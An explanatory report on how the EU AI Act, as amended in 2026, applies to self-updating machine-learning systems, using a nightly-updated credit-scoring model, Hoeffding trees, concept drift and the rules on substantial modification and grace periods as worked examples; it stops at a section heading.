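# What the EU AI Act requires of machine-learning systems that keep learning from changing data

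## The AI Act and models that learn from a data stream

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act's strictest duties short of a ban follow the pattern of European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against a list of requirements, documents the check, puts a CE mark on the product and sells it. This pattern suits products that do not change after they leave the factory, such as toasters, but some machine-learning systems keep changing. A system that produces credit scores or electricity forecasts may learn from new data every night, and after a year its answers can be quite different from those it gave when its maker checked it.

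### Roles and risk tiers

Most duties fall on the provider and the deployer. Under Article 3(3), the provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Under Article 3(4), the deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows both definitions unchanged. One firm can hold both roles, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use" in putting into service. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own loan desk is therefore both provider and deployer.

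The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems come next and have the heaviest duties. The third level covers systems that have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems, which make up most of the market, have almost no duties under the Act.

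Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I (such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices), or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party check. In the second, the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to recruitment, credit and policing. Neither case depends on the kind of model in the system or how often it changes.

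### The check before release

A high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that the system meets these requirements.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system and no outsider examines it before release. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) complies with Article 17. It then checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and finally verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match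 that documentation.

Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which notified bodies currently have a role, as recital 43 of the 2026 amendment confirms. Article 43(1) requires a biometric system to be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses internal control. Products under Annex I follow the procedure of their own sector. Recital 20 adds that an AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body if the sectoral law offers a route through harmonised standards.

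Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking under Article 48. The marking is the provider's own statement, and under internal control no authority awards or countersigns it. For an adaptive credit score, the provider therefore writes the only description of what was assessed.

### The state of the standards

The Act's requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and logging are hard to test against without more concrete criteria, which harmonised standards are meant to supply. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed under Article 40 to comply with the requirements it covers.

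The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed the first deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. It gives the extended deadline as August 2025. A timetable from the Council of the European Union gives August 2026, which is more plausible because the Commission revised its request only in June 2025. To save time, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final formal vote on a draft that had passed its public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this step exceptional and temporary.

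One standard, EN 18286, is in place, covering the quality management system of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference. A Luxembourg government data sheet of July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists the other standards as drafts. They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and the conformity assessment framework. European Parliament Research still listed them as under development in late October. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, as reported in the European Ombudsman's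 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The standards are arriving in an unhelpful order for providers of adaptive systems. EN 18286 is relevant because Article 17 requires procedures for managing modifications, but it covers how an organisation runs itself. The drafts that deal with the model, such as those on what a log must contain or how to measure bias, are still missing.

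### Dates, and a dispute about the delay

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The 2026 amendment delayed the Annex III date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definitions; the first eight bans |
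| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, high-risk rules excepted |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate and child abuse imagery; marking duties for older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

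According to recital 40, the legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and on monitoring after release are outside those sections, and the recital does not list them. They have little effect for now, though, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

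In recitals 2 and 40, the legislators attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. They said these problems together would have raised the cost of compliance beyond what the old date justified. The European Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the purpose as preventing legal uncertainty.

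In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's troubles lie in its design, and that a provider without a standard to follow today may well still lack one when the new date comes. She also doubts that a standard written for every sector can be of much use in any of them, and she points to a shortage of notified bodies competent across several product laws. The first standard took legal effect six weeks after she wrote, so progress has not stopped entirely, but her other doubts stand. The shortage of notified bodies matters for medical devices but hardly at all for credit or recruitment, where providers assess themselves.

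Systems already in use get a grace period under Article 111(2). Recital 39 explains that it covers every unit of a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant change of design makes the full duties apply. It is not obvious whether a model that updates part of itself every night keeps its design, and the answer will matter to any firm running such a system in November 2027.

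### Streams, and two ways of keeping up with them

A data stream is a sequence of records that arrive continuously and in order, usually too many to store and revisit in full. Card payments and electricity meter readings are examples.

Periodic retraining replaces a model at intervals with one fitted to newer data. The provider assembles a training set, fits a candidate, tests it on held-out records and swaps it in, so every version has a release date and a test report. Online learning updates the model while it is in use, with each new record or small batch, and often discards the data afterwards. It needs less memory and can follow changes sooner, but it has no pause for testing unless the provider builds one in, for instance by updating a copy and releasing it only if it passes.

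Suppose a consumer lender uses a scoring model it built itself to score 2,000 applicants a day, and accepts half of them. Twelve months after granting a loan, the lender learns whether the borrower repaid, and every night it updates the model with that day's results. This is online learning in nightly batches. Refitting the whole model once a month on the last three years of loans would instead be periodic retraining.

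Because of the delay, tonight's 1,000 results come from loans that the lender granted a year ago, using scores from a model some 365 updates older than the current one. About 365,000 loans do not yet have a result. The 1,000 applicants the lender rejects each day never produce one, so the model learns only from the kind of applicant it already favours.

### Concept drift

The data that reach the lender's model follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), where x is what the lender knows about an applicant and y is whether that person repays. P(x) describes the mix of applicants, and P(y|x), which the model tries to estimate, describes how likely each kind of applicant is to repay. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) over time.

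Suppose that a fifth of borrowers spend over 40% of their income on debts, and that 10% of these default, compared with 2% of the others. The overall default rate is 3.6%. If the lender then advertises to a more indebted public and the heavily indebted group grows to 40% of borrowers, the overall rate rises to 5.2%. The mix of borrowers, P(x), has changed, but the risk for each kind of borrower, P(y|x), is the same, so the model is as good as before.

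Now leave the mix alone and let interest rates climb, so that 18% of the heavily indebted default. The overall rate again rises to 5.2%, but this time the model understates the risk of a fifth of its borrowers by almost half. The lender's headline figure is identical in the two cases, and only one of them is concept drift. (A change in P(x) can do harm too. A model that has seen few heavily indebted people may have estimated their risk badly, and the error starts to count when more of them apply.)

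### How a Hoeffding tree learns

A decision tree sorts an applicant into a leaf through a series of questions and predicts risk from the past records in that leaf. Ordinary tree-building programs go through the whole data set to choose each question, which is not possible with a stream. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten, 2000) introduced the Hoeffding tree, which chooses each question using a limited number of records and a statistical bound to determine how many are enough.

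1. The tree begins as a single leaf. For each attribute, such as income or debt burden, the leaf holds counts of how many borrowers with each value repaid and how many defaulted.
2. A new record passes down the tree to its leaf and raises the counts there. The program then discards the record.
3. After every 200 records in a leaf, the program calculates the information gain of each attribute, meaning how far a split on it would reduce the uncertainty about repayment, in bits.
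4. It takes the gap between the best attribute and the second best and compares it with ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n). Here n is the number of records in the leaf, R is the range of the quantity (1 bit where there are two outcomes) and δ is the error probability that the designer accepts.
5. If the gap exceeds ε, the leaf turns into a question with new leaves below it. If not, the leaf goes on collecting.

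The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent observations exceeds the true average by more than ε with probability at most δ. So when the gap is larger than ε, the attribute that leads in the sample would very probably also lead on unlimited data.

With δ at one in ten million, the value Domingos and Hulten used, ε is 0.09 after 1,000 records, 0.028 after 10,000 and 0.009 after 100,000. The lender's tree will be slow to split because defaults are rare, which leaves little uncertainty to remove. With the figures above (before any drift), a split at the 40% debt mark gains only about 0.017 bits. If the runner-up gains 0.007, the gap is 0.01, and ε falls below it only after about 80,600 records, or 81 nights of results.

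In practice the tree would probably split much sooner, because of a tie rule that Domingos and Hulten added. Once ε falls below a threshold, 0.05 in their experiments, the tree splits on the leading attribute anyway, on the theory that two nearly equal attributes are both good enough. The lender reaches that threshold on the fourth night, long before the bound has separated the two candidates. When outcomes are rare, the usual threshold therefore lets the tree split without the guarantee, and a provider who wants to rely on the guarantee has to choose a far smaller threshold.

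The nightly changes are also uneven. With the tie rule off, the updates change the counts only slightly for eighty nights. On the next night the leaf splits, and the predicted risk of its heavily indebted applicants jumps from 3.6% to 10%. A lender that refuses everyone above 5% would now refuse all of these applicants, though it would have accepted them the day before and nothing about them or the economy has changed. In a tree with many leaves, the jump affects only the people in the leaf that splits.

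In 2013, Leszek Rutkowski and colleagues noted that Hoeffding's inequality does not strictly apply to information gain, which is not an average of independent observations, and they derived a more demanding bound. A more serious problem for a lender is that the mathematics assumes all records come from one unchanging distribution, an assumption that fails under drift. The original tree never reverses a split. Hulten, Laurie Spencer and Domingos addressed this in 2001 with a version that grows an alternative branch beside an ageing one and switches to it when it predicts better, though the switch is another sudden change.

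### What "may exhibit adaptiveness" does

The AI Act calls this behaviour "adaptiveness". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use.

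Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it does not have to. A system that never changes after release is still an AI system if it infers its outputs, so a provider cannot leave the Act's scope by freezing the model. Adapting to new data also does not by itself make a program an AI system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude basic predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of all past days, even though its forecast changes every night.

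A system's risk tier is the same whether or not it keeps learning. A credit-scoring model is high-risk even if it is frozen, and a spam filter is lightly regulated even if it learns from every click. Adaptation matters within the high-risk tier, where an unforeseen change after release may count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment.

### Which stream applications are high-risk

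| Application | Typical stream | High-risk? | Ground in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring loan applicants | Repayments | Yes | Annex III, point 5(b) |
| Ranking job applicants | Recruiters' choices | Yes | Annex III, point 4(a) |
| Targeting job advertisements | Clicks | Yes | Annex III, point 4(a) |
| Protecting a power grid from overload | Grid sensors | Yes, as a safety component | Annex III, point 2 |
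| Detecting financial fraud | Card payments | No | Exception in point 5(b) |
| Filtering spam | Users' reports | Usually not | No entry in Annex III |
| Forecasting demand in shops | Sales | Usually not | No entry in Annex III |

Ranking adverts by expected clicks is a classic use of online learning. The technique is unregulated when used for shoe adverts, but it is high-risk when its intended purpose is to target job adverts, a case that is easy to overlook.

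Grid control is harder to classify, and the amendment has changed the test. Under the new Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Recital 7 excludes systems that solely optimise performance. A model that cuts off load to prevent a blackout therefore falls within the definition, while one that schedules power purchases at the lowest price appears to fall outside it. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. If operators come to depend on the purchasing forecast to keep supply and demand in balance, a bad forecast could create that danger, and the recital may not be enough to exclude the model, because it is only an aid to interpretation.

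The fraud exception also depends on the system's purpose. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those used to detect financial fraud. A lender that also used its fraud score to set credit limits would be evaluating creditworthiness, whatever the product was called. The exception applies only to point 5(b), so a model that looks for fraud among benefit claimants may fall under the separate entry on public assistance.

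Providers of borderline systems have little official guidance so far. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published a draft with worked examples, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation ran until 23 July and the final text was due by the end of the year. The guidelines were still a draft in early December. Even the final version will not settle disputes. According to the part on general principles (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

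The lender's applicants are natural persons, so point 5(b) applies; it would not apply to a firm that lent only to companies. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, as credit scoring does. From 2 December 2027 the lender is therefore both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, which it assesses by internal control. If the lender is a regulated financial institution, Article 17(4) treats most of the quality management duty as fulfilled through its existing governance rules under financial services law, so it needs the quality management standard, the only one finished, less than it needs the others.

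If it puts the system into service that day, the first repayment results for loans the system approved will arrive in December 2028, after about 365 nightly updates.

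## Substantial modification, or when a changed system counts as new

Whether any of those 365 updates obliges the lender to assess its system again depends on Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification. The definition already applies, and the 2026 amendment left it alone. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a modification is substantial if it meets four conditions:

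1. It is a change to an AI system.
2. It comes after the system's placing on the market or putting into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
4. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The size of a change does not determine whether it counts as a substantial modification. A provider can replace most of a model without making a substantial modification if its conformity assessment provided for the replacement, but an unplanned change to a single line of code can count as one.

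### Reading the conditions

The date of release is usually clear, but live tests make it less so. Suppose the lender wants to try an unplanned new version of its scoring model on one applicant in twenty before switching everyone over. Daniel Schnurr notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the regulation think tank CERRE, that such a test could count as either research on the new version or use of a modified system. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, but requires a test plan, registration and the consent of the people involved. If the lender skips those steps and lets the new version decide about real applicants, the more natural reading is that it has put a modified system into use.

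The hardest question is when a change affects compliance. On a narrow reading, it does so only if the system now fails a requirement it used to meet. That would make a new assessment pointless, because the system would be certain to fail it. On a broader reading, a change affects compliance if the old evidence no longer shows that the system passes. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports the broader reading, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Neither change makes a credit model unlawful, but both are reasons to test it again. However, a recital cannot widen an article, and Article 3(23) requires an actual effect.

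The definition also makes no distinction between changes that improve a system and changes that worsen it. An update that makes the lender's model more accurate for young borrowers affects compliance, as does one that makes it less accurate.

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that describes the purpose broadly, and tests the system for all of it, is less likely to have a later version count as new. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines, before any modification, how the work of reassessment is divided between a vendor and its customers.

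### Who has to do what

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer keeps using the system. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new AI system. The lender would go through internal control again and sign a new declaration of conformity. If a notified body certified the original, as can happen with biometric systems, that body decides under point 4.7 of Annex VII whether the change needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. In practice, these duties begin with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

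The assessment has to come before use, which is hard to ensure when a model updates itself. If a nightly update goes beyond what the lender planned, the lender finds out in the morning at the earliest, when the unassessed system is already scoring applicants. The lender can remedy this by keeping a snapshot, a stored copy of the model's exact state at one moment, and going back to it while assessing the new version.

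The duties can also move to someone else. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- it makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk;
- it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so.

Article 25 starts to apply at the same time. Under Article 25(2), which the European Union expanded in 2026, the original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it generally has to give the new provider information and technical access. A shop chain that modifies an off-the-shelf hiring tool may therefore have to write technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

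### A rule from product-safety law

The idea of substantial modification predates the AI Act. If a factory rebuilds a machine so thoroughly that the original safety check no longer means much, EU product law treats it as a new product. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, has three criteria, which CERRE quotes: the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. It also has a parallel test for software, and allows manufacturers to treat updates as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance.

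The rule most similar to the AI Act's is in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III. Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance* reproduces the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of substantial modification, which includes the same two effects as the AI Act's but does not require the change to be unplanned.

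| | Blue Guide | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does planning exempt a change? | Yes, if the risk assessment foresaw it | Not under the definition | Yes, if the conformity assessment provided for it |
| Which effect counts? | A different hazard or a higher risk | An effect on compliance, or a new purpose | An effect on compliance, or a new purpose |
| Must someone supply the product again? | Yes, or put it into service | Yes, for a new placement on the market | No |

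In practice, the Commission has made planning relevant again to the cybersecurity test. According to CERRE, the Commission told manufacturers in draft guidance to consider whether a software update creates new or greater risks that they did not anticipate in the original risk assessment. The factors include new threat vectors, new attack scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission adopted the final version, with 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Like the draft, it is non-binding. According to Orrick's law-firm summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an update is substantial under the final version if it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the product's cybersecurity risk profile or affects compliance.

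Under both the Blue Guide and the cybersecurity guidance, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If the same holds under the AI Act, a vendor that redesigns the login screen of a credit-scoring tool would have little to redo. A provider that retrains the model would have to redo much more, because nearly every test of accuracy, robustness and bias depends on the model.

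Schnurr thinks the cybersecurity guidance is more useful for its method than for its thresholds. The method applies only partly to retraining, though. An engineer can often tell from an update's description that it opens a new network connection, which attackers could use. But the description "retrained on last year's data" doesn't show whether a model now ranks women lower, so the finished model has to be tested.

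### A hiring tool and its variants

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk tool to screen job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification, and that seems right, since the tool has new data, a new function and a further use listed in Annex III. The retailer would then become the provider. His four variants, which each keep only one kind of change, are harder to classify.

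The HR department routinely retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and the results shift somewhat between demographic groups. For example, a tool that used to shortlist 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men might now shortlist 175 women and 225 men. The overall rate is still 20%. The Act sets no limit on the gap between groups, but Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training data for bias and act on what it finds, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy. Whether the shift counts as a substantial modification therefore depends largely on what the provider promised in its own assessment. If it undertook to keep the women's rate at no less than 80% of the men's, a rule of thumb from US employment law, the tool is now at 78% and outside the range the provider assessed. If it made no such promise, there is no figure to measure the shift against. A vaguer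 assessment makes a substantial modification harder to prove, although an authority could reply that an assessment of a hiring tool with no limit on bias was never adequate.

In another variant, the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the weights of the scoring criteria and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes the system even though the code and training data stay the same, because the settings determine its output. Article 3(23) requires the change to be foreseen in the conformity assessment, so it is not enough that the vendor expected customers to use the page. If the vendor tested weights for work experience between 20% and 50%, the assessment covers a retailer that sets 40%, but probably not one that sets 90%, which would lower the ranking of everyone who has taken time out to raise children. A vendor can avoid the problem by limiting the weights to the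 range it has tested.

The retailer might instead leave the tool unchanged and use it for every job it advertises, from cashier to finance director. The assessed purpose was entry-level shop work, so the new use goes beyond it. Schnurr finds the case ambiguous because recruitment for any job falls under the same entry in Annex III, and no guidance yet indicates how far a provider or deployer may extend a purpose within one entry. Article 3(23) covers a change to the system that results in a new purpose, but this system has not changed. Article 25(1)(c) covers a change of purpose alone, but only for systems that were not already high-risk. Read strictly, neither provision applies, and the retailer would only be in breach of Article 26, which obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. Recital 128, however, treats a system as new whenever its intended purpose changes. The recital's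 reading makes more sense, because testing a tool on cashiers does not show how well it assesses finance directors.

In the last variant, the tool runs on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and the vendor swaps in a newer version that significantly alters the tool's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider, so it is responsible for any new assessment. For Schnurr, whether the swap is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it or the Act's exception for systems that continue to learn applies. The exception looks like a poor fit, because Recital 128 describes a system that automatically adapts how it carries out its functions, not a vendor installing another company's latest model. A vendor that had tested the tool on several models and set minimum scores for any successor would have a better case under the ordinary condition that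 it planned the change.

### Drift under an unchanged model

Suppose the lender switches off nightly learning and keeps its model as it was on the day of the assessment. Interest rates then rise, and the resulting concept drift makes the model understate the risk of heavily indebted borrowers. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so the system's compliance is now in doubt even though its parameters haven't changed.

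A change in the economy, such as a rise in interest rates, is very probably not a substantial modification under Article 3(23), because the definition requires a change to the AI system. Recital 128 is broader and covers any change that may affect a system's compliance, without specifying where the change occurs, but both of its examples are changes to software. The intended purpose also stays the same because it is what the provider specified in the instructions, even if one could argue that it includes the context of use and that the context has changed.

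The answer is less obvious for models that are only nominally frozen. Many systems rescale their inputs before passing them to the model, for instance by comparing an applicant's income with the average of recent applicants. If the system stores that average and updates it every night, the same applicant can get a different score the next day even though the model's parameters have not changed. The stored average is part of the system, so updating it changes the system, and a provider that advertises a frozen model should include such quantities in its assessment.

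People still have some protection when drift is excluded, because the provider must monitor the system and, under Article 20, correct, disable or withdraw it if it no longer complies. Oddly, though, a lender that repairs an outdated model with an unplanned retraining may trigger a new assessment, because the repair affects compliance, while leaving the model alone triggers none. Under the Blue Guide's test, a repair that lowers the risk would not count as a substantial modification, provided it created no new kind of hazard. Reading the AI Act the same way would help careful providers, but the neutral wording of Article 3(23) does not obviously allow it.

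### The same system over time, and at one time

A law that can treat a changed system as new needs some notion of what makes a system the same. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has such a notion for comparing one system at two different times, but not for comparing two systems at the same time.

To illustrate change over time, he describes a model that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. When a respiratory disease breaks out among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unequal treatment by age, and adds explanations of how a patient would have to differ to get another priority. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. In his other case, one vendor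 offers two biometric identification systems, A and B, to two airports. Both rely on the same open-source models, and the authorities find them equally accurate. System A is faster, and the vendor charges far more for it.

Ferrario builds on the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artefact by its function and the social and normative setting of its design and use. He describes an AI system by its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (its commitments on accuracy, fairness, explanation and the like) and its "trustworthiness level" (a combined measure of how well it meets those commitments). A system persists between two dates if all three stay the same, and two systems are identical at a given date if all three match. The new constraints and explanations change the triage system's profile, so it does not persist unless the provider had settled those changes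 in advance. Systems A and B are identical if both include speed in their commitments and their levels are equal.

The parallel with how the Act treats systems over time holds up to a point, since the intended purpose corresponds to the function and the high-risk requirements to the profile. But the Act considers whether a change was planned, which could hardly matter in a theory of identity. If two hospitals ran identical triage models and made identical updates, but only one provider had included the update in its assessment, that provider's system would count as the old one and the other's as new. This is a reasonable way to decide when to repeat a check, but it is little help in judging whether the two models are still what they were.

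The combined level fits the Act even less well. Ferrario proposes it so that a temporary dip in one dimension does not trigger a new assessment while the others remain high. But Article 8 requires a high-risk system to comply with all the requirements, so greater accuracy cannot offset greater bias. The combined score of the hiring tool above might stay flat while the women's shortlisting rate fell to 78% of the men's.

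The gap exists but is smaller than Ferrario suggests. His claim rests partly on the premise that no harmonised product law can apply to "stand-alone" systems, meaning those that are high-risk because of Annex III. But Article 43(3) has a rule for systems that fall under both Annex III and a product law in Annex I, and the Cyber Resilience Act can cover a hiring tool that customers install on their own computers. The guidance on that law also contains a test for whether two products are distinct at one time. Orrick reports that software variants count as distinct products if they differ in their components, configurations or enabled functions, so A and B might well be distinct because their interfaces differ. Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, which the legislators adopted after Ferrario's paper came out, also compares systems at one time when it extends a grace period to units of "the same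 type and model", but it defines neither "type" nor "model" and applies only to that grace period.

Ferrario's point about faults is stronger evidence for it than the airport dispute, where a buyer can decide what extra speed is worth without deciding whether A and B are one system. When one copy of a system causes harm, an authority has to decide whether to act against the other copies, which is much harder when the copies keep learning. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool to twelve retailers and each copy learns nightly from its own applicants. After the first night there are twelve different models under one declaration of conformity. If one of them starts to penalize women, tests on it prove little about the other eleven, and the Act does not specify how alike the copies must be for evidence about one to count for the rest.

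### Older systems and "significant changes in their designs"

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start keep their grace period under Article 111(2) unless they later undergo significant changes in their designs. The article sets the cutoff at the date on which Chapter III applies. Parts of that chapter already apply, but the grace period makes sense only if the cutoff is the date the high-risk rules start, which for a credit model is 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

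A substantial modification is a departure from an assessment, and an older system has never had one. A significant change to such a system therefore cannot literally be "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification, despite the wording of Recital 177 of the original Act. If it were, every nightly update that affects accuracy would end the exemption, because the provider could not have planned for it in an assessment that never took place. A workable test would depend only on whether the change would matter to a system that had to meet the high-risk requirements. The recital also covers changes of intended purpose, whereas the article covers only changes in design. A retailer that moves an old hiring tool from recruitment to promotions without redesigning it would keep the exemption under the article and lose it under the recital.

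Recital 39 is inconsistent about how much change ends the exemption. One sentence requires a design that "remains unchanged", while a later one refers to a "significant change". The article itself uses the looser wording, so small design changes should not end the exemption.

For a model that updates itself, the result depends on whether its design is the learning procedure or the model that the procedure has produced so far. In the lender's Hoeffding tree, the procedure consists of the list of attributes, the error probability δ, the tie threshold and the rule for splitting a leaf, while the model is the current tree with its questions and counts. The tree can grow for years without the design changing if the design is the procedure, but if the design is the current tree, it changes at the latest when the next leaf splits.

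The Act's wording favours treating the procedure as the design. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, describes design specifications as the general logic of the system and its algorithms, along with the key design choices and what the system optimises for. A new question in one branch of a tree does not fall under any of these. However, the same item also includes the expected output and its quality, so a model whose results had changed greatly through learning would be harder to defend as the same design. Adding a new attribute such as rent payments would change the design on either view, as would lowering the tie threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, a one-line edit that would make the lender's tree take far longer to split.

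The financial consequences may be large. If the design is the procedure, a lender that puts its self-updating model into service on 1 November 2027 can run it indefinitely without the high-risk duties, while a competitor that starts on 2 December must meet all of them. The exempt lender also has a reason never to improve its procedure. A vendor gains even more, because under Recital 39 the date of a model's first unit is decisive. ("Model" here means a product line, as with cars, rather than a machine-learning model.) The vendor could sell one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling copies in 2029 without the high-risk duties. The recital leaves open whether those later copies may contain what the tool has learned since 2027.

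CERRE recommends the EU's guidance on changes to medical software as a model for the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, because the guidance has a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. But the guidance interprets a transitional rule for devices with older certificates, so it is a closer match for Article 111(2), the AI Act's own transitional rule, than for Article 3(23), which defines substantial modification.

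### The missing guidelines

Article 96(1) requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's planned documents, but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, which cover only whether a system is high-risk, the Commission promises separate guidance on requirements and obligations. The 2026 amendment sets deadlines in August and September 2027 for some other guidance, but none for the guidelines on substantial modification.

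Schnurr wants the guidelines to include criteria for when a change affects compliance, such as new functions or a significant shift in accuracy, bias or robustness. He also wants a typology of changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight, with lists of changes that do and do not count. He argues that routine updates should as a rule stay outside the regime, perhaps with a periodic check on their combined effect. CERRE's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and companies that constantly update their software would benefit from such a rule. Still, the argument has merit, because providers will make fewer improvements if they fear a new assessment after each one.

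The lists would help a vendor about to replace its language model more than they would help the lender. Retraining on new data can be harmless one month and harmful the next, so an entry for "retraining" would sometimes be wrong on either list. The lender needs to know how much its error rates can shift, and for which groups of borrowers, before the change affects compliance. Until the Commission or a harmonised standard sets a threshold, the lender has to choose one and defend it.

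## Changes planned in advance and the exception for systems that continue to learn

The lender can write its chosen threshold into a plan for future updates, as long as it does so before release. Under the second sentence of Article 43(4), an update that follows such a plan is not a substantial modification. A good plan could therefore let the lender make all 365 updates of the first year under a single conformity assessment.

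### What the provider has to write down

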